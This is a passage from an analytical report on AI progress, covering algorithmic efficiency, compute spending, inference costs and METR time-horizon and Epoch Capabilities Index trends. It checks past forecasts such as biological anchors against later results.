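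The gains came in large, infrequent steps. An algorithm family had an average of 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, often over several decades. Sherry and Thompson contrast this with hardware, which improved smoothly.

They counted only improvements that change how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, which excludes most small gains, such as a new version that is always 20% faster. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found mostly incremental improvement that formed a fairly smooth curve. Both findings can be right, since many small refinements may come between rare changes of method. The Transformer results fit that description, with one large change of design and several refinements worth less than a factor of two each.

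The rate of improvement for classical algorithms also depends on scale. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million, and 28% for a billion, although the history of discoveries is the same in each case. For these algorithms, researchers can at least define the unit of measurement exactly, by stating the size of the problem and counting the steps.

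### Whether any record allows a hindcast

The table gives the main AI estimates in common units, with drift measured in computation instead of cost.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Fall per year | Range | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not given | −0.54 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 | −0.99 |
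| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training, extrapolated from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 | −0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, most capable models | To 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | −1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Inference, open-weight models | 2024–2025 | About 3-fold | 1.4 to 7.9 | −1.2 |
| MIRI | Training, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 at single levels | −2.8 to −4.1 |

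None of these estimates is good enough for a hindcast. The two that cover 2012 to 2023 span enough years, since some of the records Farmer and Lafond used were shorter. But a hindcast needs a separate value for each year, and these studies give only an average rate for the whole period. The 2024 study assumed steady exponential progress to get its estimate, so its smooth trend isn't evidence that progress was steady. The experiments suggest that one design change accounts for most of the total progress.

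A hindcast also needs a known outcome. A forecaster in 2023 who extended the historical rate of 2.7-fold a year would have predicted a sevenfold fall in the computation needed by 2025. At the sixfold annual rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, the actual fall would have been 36-fold, but their range runs from no change to 2,500-fold. Almost any forecast would fall within that range.

Epoch AI's essay puts software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and says this estimate might change from day to day. A severalfold improvement each year is a reasonable summary of the evidence for large models, but it is too vague for Farmer and Lafond's formula, which needs values for drift and volatility.

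Researchers could build a better record by training models of a few fixed sizes with each year's published methods and recording the computation needed to reach the same error. Small models would require little computation. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older GPUs, and their code is public. The resulting series would use the same unit throughout and have a value for every year, but it would describe small models, where progress seems to have been slowest. A series for frontier models would require someone to pay for large training runs with outdated methods.

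## How much of the capability gain came from falling costs

Chips became cheaper and algorithms improved, but developers spent far more instead of cutting their bills. To predict capability from a cost forecast, a forecaster therefore also needs to know how fast budgets will grow and how much extra computation improves performance.

### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Effective compute combines physical computation with algorithmic efficiency, and physical computation is the money spent multiplied by the computation that each dollar buys. In logarithms, the growth rates add:

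growth in effective compute = growth in spending + growth in computation per dollar + algorithmic progress

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Computation per dollar grows 49% a year, which accounts for about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale (0.40 of 1.61 in natural logarithms). The rest must come from increased spending, which implies that the cost of a frontier training run grows about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's own figure is 3.5-fold.

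That agreement is weak evidence, because researchers often calculate training costs from computation and chip prices, as Epoch AI did in its 2023 study of training costs. Physical quantities provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the speed of the chips in large training runs had grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the runs 1.53-fold. Running more chips for longer costs proportionally more, and the chips have also become more expensive. The 5.5-fold price difference between Nvidia's P100 and its GB300 works out at about 21% a year. Multiplying 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.21 gives spending growth of 3.1-fold a year, which is reasonably close given that the periods differ.

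Algorithmic progress is the least certain term. The table uses three values from the range of published estimates, with training compute growing fivefold a year in each case. (Shares may not add to 100% because of rounding.)

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from spending | Share from hardware | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 45% | 15% | 41% |
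| 6-fold | 30-fold | 36% | 12% | 53% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 31% | 10% | 59% |

Falling costs account for 55% to 69% of the growth in effective compute if they include algorithmic progress, and 10% to 15% if they include only cheaper hardware. Hardware is the only one of the three terms with a price record good enough for Farmer and Lafond's method.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Over the same period, hardware that improved by 49% a year would have let a fixed budget buy only about ten times as much compute. A forecaster who knew the hardware trend perfectly in 2020 but assumed constant budgets would have underestimated training compute by a factor of about a thousand.

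Falling hardware prices have played a much larger part in the growth of computing as a whole than in the growth of AI training. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) estimates the total stock of computing power in the United States over several decades and finds that falling prices drove almost all of its growth, since investment rose only modestly. The computing power used for AI training has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and even over that fairly long period, Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to increased spending.

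For 2026 models, the fivefold annual growth in training compute is mostly an assumption, because nobody outside the companies can check whether the trend held. Epoch AI gives the rate a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, but the largest training run it knows of is still that of xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend held, the largest run of November 2026 took around 4 × 10^27 operations.

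Company accounts are a partial substitute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include spending on experiments and serving customers, so they could keep growing at that pace even if the largest training runs had stopped growing.

### From computation to a benchmark score

More effective compute lowers a model's error rate, but a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. A common way to connect the two is:

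logit(score) = a + b × ln(effective compute)

A straight line in logits is an S-curve in percentages. If the logarithm of effective compute grows by g a year, the score grows at a rate of:

b × g × score × (1 − score)

The last two factors make growth fastest at a score of 50% and slow it towards zero as the score nears 0% or 100%. The table shows a model series whose logit rises by exactly 1 a year.

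| Year | Logit | Score | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% | |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% | 13 points |
| 2 | −0.20 | 45% | 22 points |
| 3 | 0.80 | 69% | 24 points |
| 4 | 1.80 | 86% | 17 points |
| 5 | 2.80 | 94% | 8 points |

Underlying progress is steady over these five years, but an observer who saw only the scores might report an acceleration in year two and a slowdown in year four.

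Gundlach and colleagues derive this form from two earlier studies, by Owen and by Ruan and co-authors, which found that scores follow an S-curve in the logarithm of training compute. The computation for each token of output rises with model size, which rises roughly with the square root of training compute, so scores should also follow an S-curve in the logarithm of inference cost. That last step is an inference, and it fits larger models better than longer reasoning, because a model can reason for longer without being larger.

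The S-curve is hard to see in a short stretch of data. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows that scores on mathematics and programming problems, plotted against the logarithm of computation, look like straight lines over a narrow range but bend at both ends over a wide enough one. A forecaster with data only from the middle of the curve can't tell where the bend will come. The formula also assumes that the curve starts at zero, but a model that guesses gets about 25% on GPQA Diamond, the set of four-option, PhD-level science questions used in several of the price studies.

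With these reservations, we can estimate how a cost trend affects a benchmark score. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the logit of the record score on GPQA Diamond rose by about 1.0 a year. The estimate assumes that this logit is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, and that hardware accounts for 12% of the growth in that logarithm. A model series that starts at 50% would then reach 95% after three years of progress from all sources, or 59% with cheaper hardware alone.

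Douglas and Verstyuk connect computation to results in a different way, with an economist's production function:

output = A × computation^0.2 × labour^0.8

The exponent of 0.2 comes from the finances of American research organisations, which pay their employees about 80% of the value they add. It explains the long-standing mismatch between computing resources, which doubled about every two years, and the number of AI papers and patents, which doubled every ten. In this model, a fivefold increase in computation raises output by only 38%, and a 49% increase raises it by 8%. The model fits papers and patents well over the long run, but the benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three years, faster than the model predicts. The exponent probably also understates the role of computation at today's AI developers, which spend their money very differently from ordinary research organisations.

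### The rising cost of each answer

Developers can also raise a model's score after training by letting it write more before it answers, which costs more to run. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much of the progress on three benchmarks was associated with higher running costs. They first regressed the logit of the score on time alone. Then they added the logarithm of the cost of running the benchmark, so that the time coefficient measured progress at a fixed cost.

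| Benchmark | Models in the regression | Observations | Logit gain per year | Logit gain per year at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | Price-performance frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Price-performance frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record scores only | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
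| OTIS Mock AIME | Record scores only | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record scores only | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

With cost held fixed, progress was about half as fast on the science questions, 15% slower in mathematics and 19% slower in software, though the software estimate has a large standard error. Tests with a spending cap gave similar results. The best science score under a given cap levelled off, whereas in mathematics a model that cost 10 cents to run matched what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

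The last three rows don't fit this pattern. Among models that set a record, controlling for cost made no difference in science and raised the estimated progress in mathematics. These regressions have only five to seven observations, and cost and time rise together in them, so it is almost impossible to separate their effects. The Nordhaus law failed for the same reason in the tests on past technologies. The larger samples are a better guide, though the association they show doesn't prove that spending caused the gains.

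The estimated fall in cost also depends on whether score is regressed on cost or cost on score. In the science data, the logit of the score is 0.57 higher for each additional unit of log cost at a fixed date, and it rises by 0.68 a year at a fixed cost. Dividing 0.68 by 0.57 gives a yearly fall of 1.19 in the log cost of a fixed score, or 3.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues regressed cost on score with the same kind of sample and got 5.3-fold. Scatter in the data flattens the estimated slope in either direction, so neither number is exact.

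The cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold. These rates allow a rough check on the regressions. If the cost of the best model triples while the cost of any fixed score falls tenfold, reaching the new level with last year's methods would have taken 30 times the old budget. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 32% of that 30-fold increase. With an 18-fold rise and a 5-fold fall, it accounts for 64%. The regression result for science, about half, lies between these two shares.

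### Whether longer reasoning explains the gains

Toby Ord has argued that most recent progress came from this second kind of spending. Reasoning models get additional training by reinforcement learning (RL), in which they attempt problems and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. This training is a one-time cost, but the longer answers it makes useful add to the cost each time the model is used.

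Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the two effects by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its answers and read off the score it would get at the earlier model's length. The amount by which that score exceeds the earlier model's is the gain from RL at a fixed cost. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers, up to 30 times as long.

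| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This is a clean comparison, but it involves only one pair of models from early in the development of reasoning models. The split also depends on which step comes first. Ord says the earlier model had not learned to use long chains of reasoning productively, so lengthening its answers first would have achieved little, and nearly all the gain would then be attributed to RL. His percentages therefore measure who pays, and when, better than they measure what caused the improvement.

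Ord's results also seem to conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Longer answers account for 92% of the gain in mathematics in Ord's comparison, yet Gundlach and colleagues find that controlling for cost reduces the measured rate of progress in mathematics by only 15%. The results probably differ because Ord measures the jump when one company introduced long reasoning, while Gundlach and colleagues cover about 19 months, during which the cost of using that reasoning fell quickly.

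In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) went further and argued that RL itself gives poor returns, so future progress will depend more on inference and will be slower. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100-fold more inference compute.

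Jean-Stanislas Denain replied for Epoch AI that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the charts contained few data points. He also pointed to a much smaller-scale experiment in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold estimate to 100-fold, because it halves the logarithm of the computation required. The estimate also depends on how one accounts for the S-curve. The charts imply about 4,300-fold if gains are measured in percentage points and about 11,000-fold if they are measured in logits. OpenAI's charts support the claim that early RL was inefficient but provide little evidence about RL in 2026.

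Denain's main objection was that the cost of inference doesn't stay high. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but a threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to fivefold a year. Denain estimated that inference costs generally fall very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. He conceded that the decline might slow, because a model below some minimum size may never work well as an agent. He also conceded that small models which learn from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

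### Cost relative to human labour

Whether rising costs limit the use of AI depends on what the alternative costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compared the cost of AI agents with that of software engineers, using a chart from the research organisation METR. METR rates models by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of attempting a task by the time a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

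The engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the agents of 2025 cost between 40 cents (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 (OpenAI's o3) an hour, or 0.3% to 33% of the human rate. They cost much more on tasks closer to the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, and failed half the time.

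Across the models, longer horizons went with higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence and lists its weaknesses: there are few models, he did not plot the rates against release dates, and the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high. The chart couldn't establish a trend even if the prices were right. It does show that a single cost for a model can be misleading, because the same model may be far cheaper than a person on one task and no cheaper on another.

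*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a further problem with using rising costs as evidence. Suppose an agent completes a one-hour task for $3.60, which is 3% of the human price, and its successor completes a four-hour task for $14.40. The cost of the task has quadrupled, but so has the length of the task, and the agent still costs 3% of what a person would. Redwood Research would not count this as inference scaling, a term it reserves for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost.

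The distinction matters for forecasting because only the second kind of growth has a natural limit. An agent that costs 3% as much as a person can become 33 times as expensive, relative to the person, before it loses its price advantage. If that fraction tripled every year, the agent would cost as much as the person in a little over three years. It could take on longer and longer tasks and remain cheaper if the fraction stayed constant. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, with some exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement, and the post illustrates it with invented data.

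The argument applies less well to Gundlach and colleagues' results, because benchmark questions don't get longer. When the cost of running the best model on the same science questions rises threefold or more a year, it also rises as a fraction of the human cost. But that fraction was tiny in January 2025, when a model from the o3 series cost about 30 cents a question, the same as nine seconds of a person's time at $120 an hour.

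Ord mostly looks at what a capability costs when a model first reaches it, while Denain mostly looks at how quickly that cost then falls. If Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 is right and the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, then within six to eight months the same work would cost no more than paying an engineer to do it.

However, the delay can grow even when costs fall quickly. Suppose that each year's new capabilities cost twice as much at release, relative to human labour, as the previous year's, and that costs then fall fivefold a year. The delay until a new capability becomes affordable would grow by about five months every year (ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years), and affordable capability would improve about 70% as fast as the frontier. Ord's claim that practical uses will fall further and further behind the frontier therefore still holds despite Denain's reply, provided that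 relative costs at release are rising. Nobody has yet published good enough data to show whether they are.

### If spending growth slows

Epoch AI's 2023 study predicted, partly on intuition, that growth in the cost of the largest training run would slow to about 1.6-fold a year from 2025. Current estimates of 3.5-fold for training runs and 3-fold to 4-fold for company spending suggest that this was too low, but this is uncertain because figures for 2026 models are missing.

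Spending on computation can't keep growing fourfold a year for much longer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If that grew fourfold annually, it would reach $640 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies combined at nearly $700 billion, part of which goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance.

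Money is getting tighter for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, but it may not be the first limit on their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on reserves. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Axios reported that even record spending was not buying enough computing capacity to meet demand.

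The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the compute used for training. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, with some signs of further slowing that were not statistically significant. At that rate, training compute can grow fivefold a year only if the largest runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips. If run duration keeps growing 1.53-fold a year, as it has since 2018, the share would have to rise by about 30% a year.

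The length of a training run and the share of chips it uses both have limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as a soft upper limit on the length of a run. The share of chips has more room to grow, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Once both reach their limits, the largest training runs can grow only as fast as the supply of computing power.

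| Growth in training compute per year | What it assumes | Effective compute per year, with 3-fold algorithmic progress | With 6-fold algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The trend since 2020 continues | 15-fold | 30-fold |
| 2.5-fold | Training grows only as fast as chip supply | 7.5-fold | 15-fold |
| 1.49-fold | Training budgets stop growing | 4.5-fold | 9-fold |

With flat budgets, progress would be markedly slower but still substantial. The logarithm of effective compute would grow 55% to 64% as fast as it does now. On a benchmark where the logit of the score now rises by 1 a year, a model series at 50% would reach 63% to 66% after a year instead of 73%.

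The lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic, because they hold the rate of algorithmic progress constant. If the value of new methods depends on scale, as the experiments with small Transformers suggest, slower growth in computation would also slow measured algorithmic progress. In the extreme case where both slow in proportion, effective compute would grow only about twofold a year under flat budgets. Experiments also need computation, so a freeze on all spending would give researchers fewer chances to find better methods.

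The fall in prices for existing capabilities would slow less at first, since chips would keep getting cheaper and models more efficient. But many cheap models are distilled from stronger ones, so if the strongest models improved more slowly, distillation would eventually produce smaller gains.

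## Capability forecasts checked against later results

Forecasters have predicted AI capability in two ways. Some project costs, such as chip prices and training budgets, and estimate what the resulting computation could achieve. Others extrapolate from past test scores. Enough forecasts of both kinds have reached their target dates to compare them with what happened. The cost-based forecasts usually looked decades ahead, while the score-based ones looked only about a year ahead.

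### Biological anchors and its inputs

The best-known forecast from cost trends is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy profoundly. She used biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how many operations the training would take. She then projected operations per dollar, spending on the largest training run, and the savings from better algorithms. Her model gave a 46% probability that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050.

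Two years later, 169 people answered similar questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on existential risk and related subjects. Hadshar compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023). The last column of the table shows what has happened so far, based on the hardware, spending and algorithm estimates from earlier sections.

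| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 0.8 to 6 × 10^18 in 2025 (own calculation) |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Roughly $600 million in 2025 (own calculation) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 months |
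| Time for the computation needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 5 to 8 months |

Cotra's rates are averages for 2025 to 2100, and most of the superforecasters' are for 2024 to 2050, so rapid early change doesn't refute them. The questions also differed. For example, the tournament's question was about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get.

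Operations per dollar is the hardest forecast to score. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the superforecasters' and Cotra's forecasts were both already wrong and that Cotra's would prove closer, but the result depends on how long a chip lasts and how close to peak speed it runs. An H100 chip does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and cost about $26,000 in 2025. At 35% of peak speed for two years, it delivers 8 × 10^17 operations per dollar, close to the superforecasters' figure. At full speed for five years, it delivers 6 × 10^18, more than Cotra's figure. The rate of price decline is a fairer test. Both forecasts of that rate were too slow, but Cotra's was closer.

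The superforecasters' spending forecasts were much too low. Their median for 2024 and their doubling time imply that the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which at 8 × 10^17 operations per dollar cost roughly $600 million for chips alone. If that is right, one company passed the 2050 forecast 25 years early. Many participants had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor instead of extending the trend. They also lacked a key figure, GPT-4's training cost, which was still unclear when forecasting closed in October 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high, but by less than a factor of two.

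Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a goal nobody has reached. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her figure of about 30% a year with a later estimate of 200%. It attributes the gap to her reliance on AlexNet data, arguing that methods improve more slowly on such an easy task than at the frontier.

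The same post describes her spending and hardware inputs as close, which is too generous for the growth rates. Her two-year doubling of spending for 2025 to 2040, her hardware trend and her 30% multiply to growth in effective compute of about 2.4-fold a year. The post's measured figure is 10.7-fold, of which physical computation contributes 3.6-fold and algorithms threefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall. The rest comes from physical computation, including longer training runs, which her model left out. (The comparison is rough, because the measured growth mostly predates 2025.)

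Astral Codex Ten also reports that a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI once measured rates replace the assumed ones. That date still depends on the biological estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this estimate was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Records of prices and budgets can't settle that dispute, but they do show how sensitive the method is to the rates it assumes. The model treated each rate as a single known number and so left out what Farmer and Lafond would call the error from misestimating the drift.

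### Time horizons and the Capabilities Index

Forecasts of capability itself need a scale with room at the top, since a benchmark score stops at 100%. METR's time horizon supplies one in units of human working time. METR gave 228 software tasks to AI systems and, where it could, to software engineers. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the engineers who completed it. For each AI system, METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures:

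logit(probability of success) = α − β × log₂(task length)

The logit is zero at a probability of one half, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). This horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI system works, so a system with a one-hour horizon may finish a task of that difficulty in minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the data and found two weaknesses in the unit. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. More seriously, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, whereas outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are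 tenfold gains. The record therefore fails the condition of a constant unit for the period when horizons were a few minutes long. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same family of statistical methods to combine many benchmarks into one scale, much as Zhu did for his price index. It doesn't use the time people take to complete tasks, so a gain of 15 points can only be compared with other gains on the index.

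Growth looks exponential on METR's scale and linear on Epoch AI's. These are compatible because 2^(α/β) grows by a constant percentage if α rises by the same amount every year. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores from their own model and found them almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster can therefore apply a constant drift either to the logarithm of METR's horizon or directly to Epoch AI's index.

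### Two forecasts for 2026

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, or 1.67 doublings, so the trend predicted a horizon of 60 × 2^1.67 = 191 minutes, about 3.2 hours. The measured horizon was about 12 hours, 3.8 times the forecast. The doubling time between these two models was 97 days.

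The choice of starting model changes the size of the miss but not its direction:

| Starting model | Horizon | Doubling time assumed | Forecast for Opus 4.6 (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 207 days | 2.0 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 207 days | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 minutes | 89 days | 9.4 hours |

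The rate in the last row comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which fitted a trend only to models released since 2024. The forecast from this rate was far more accurate, but it covered only ten weeks.

METR also changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and a correction in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That correction is too small to explain the forecast's error, since reducing 12 hours by 20% gives 9.6 hours, still three times the forecast. Sampling error is a larger concern, because METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. It regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, and 12 hours is not far below that limit.

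Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that METR's trend comes with no advance statement of what would count against it. Farmer and Lafond's formula can supply one, because it gives a range for later results. A doubling time of 207 days is a drift of 1.22 a year in natural logarithms, and the record from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers six years. Technologies whose costs fell at that speed would have a volatility of 0.59 or 0.95, depending on the fit. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 is then 1 hour to 10.6 hours with the smaller value, and 27 minutes to 22 hours with the larger (own calculation). Its result of twelve hours is just outside the first range and well inside the second. Both volatilities come from cost data, though, and nobody has shown that capability fluctuates in the same way.

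The forecast based on Epoch AI's index was much more accurate. In data up to December 2025, the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 that month, so continuing at that rate would give a score of 165.6 on 3 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that day, scored 167. This was 1.4 points above the forecast, equal to about five weeks of progress at the earlier rate.

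The choice of starting model makes little difference here, since starting from o1 in December 2024 gives 168.5 and starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives 166.1. Epoch AI's scores shift between editions of its tables (o1 has been both 142.3 and 142.7), but by less than the forecast's error. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which it says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, so this is a convenient point to end the check. Anyone extending the comparison to newer models should recalculate the old scores with the new method.

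An accurate forecast of the index also doesn't show how well models will do useful work. That month, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee.

### The change of pace in 2024

The two forecasts differ mainly in which years of data they are based on. Epoch AI's rate is for the period after a break in the trend, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024. The best score rose about 90% faster after that date than before it, so the earlier rate was about eight points a year. METR's 207-day figure is an average over both fast and slow years.

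Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Either the date of the break is approximate or something else contributed. Astral Codex Ten also reports a bend in METR's series around 2024 and gives a similar explanation.

Extending the old rate from the trend's April 2024 value would have produced a forecast about 17 points too low by September 2026, assuming scores rose by 15 points a year over that period. At the old rate, the index would not have reached Astra's level until late 2028. Restarting from the latest score each year would have prevented the error from accumulating, but each one-year forecast would still have been about seven points too low until the estimated drift caught up with the faster rate.

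A drift estimated from a long record adjusts slowly when the trend changes. By January 2026, after two years of doublings every 89 days, METR's estimate of the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 had fallen only from 207 days to 196. The change of tasks accounts for part of any difference. Discarding the older data avoids this lag but can leave too few observations to estimate a range. In April 2025, a forecaster who used only the year since the break would have had a single yearly change.

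After the break, the trend was steady again. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 14 points a year, almost the same as its estimate nine months earlier. A constant drift has therefore described the index well since the break, but poorly over periods that include it.

### Fitting an S-curve to the same data

A plateau would break the trend in the other direction. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported one about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that had been the best of their time and fitted this curve:

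h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. The fitted curve is steepest at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025.

The S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but the two were fitted by minimising different errors. METR's regression uses the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The S-curve was fitted by minimising errors in minutes, so the latest models dominate the fit and those with horizons of a few seconds hardly count. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they measured the error only on the data they had used for fitting.

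The simple S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues failed almost at once, because new models exceeded its ceiling. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which the fit placed on 6 June 2025, so the ceiling is twice the fitted horizon on that date. That horizon can't have been much above the 214 minutes that GPT-5 reached two months later, so the ceiling was at most about seven hours (own calculation). This limit is approximate because Ge and colleagues used an earlier version of METR's data. Opus 4.6, released within days of their paper, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring.

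Their preferred model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base curve passes its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. In the spring of 2026, the 207-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just under four hours, so the combined forecast, like METR's own trend, underestimated Mythos Preview by at least a factor of four. The predicted levelling off has not been well tested. METR's plot ends with Mythos in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and its tasks are too short to measure stronger models reliably.

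Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several S-curves, with inflection points spread evenly over time, grows roughly exponentially until it passes the last inflection point. The growth rate is approximately proportional to the number of curves still in their early phase, so it falls each time one matures. Under this model, progress stays exponential only if new technologies arrive as fast as old ones mature. Growth in the time horizon has sped up since 2024, which would mean that new technologies have arrived faster than old ones matured. Past growth in any of this section's trends gives no information about whether another new technology will arrive.

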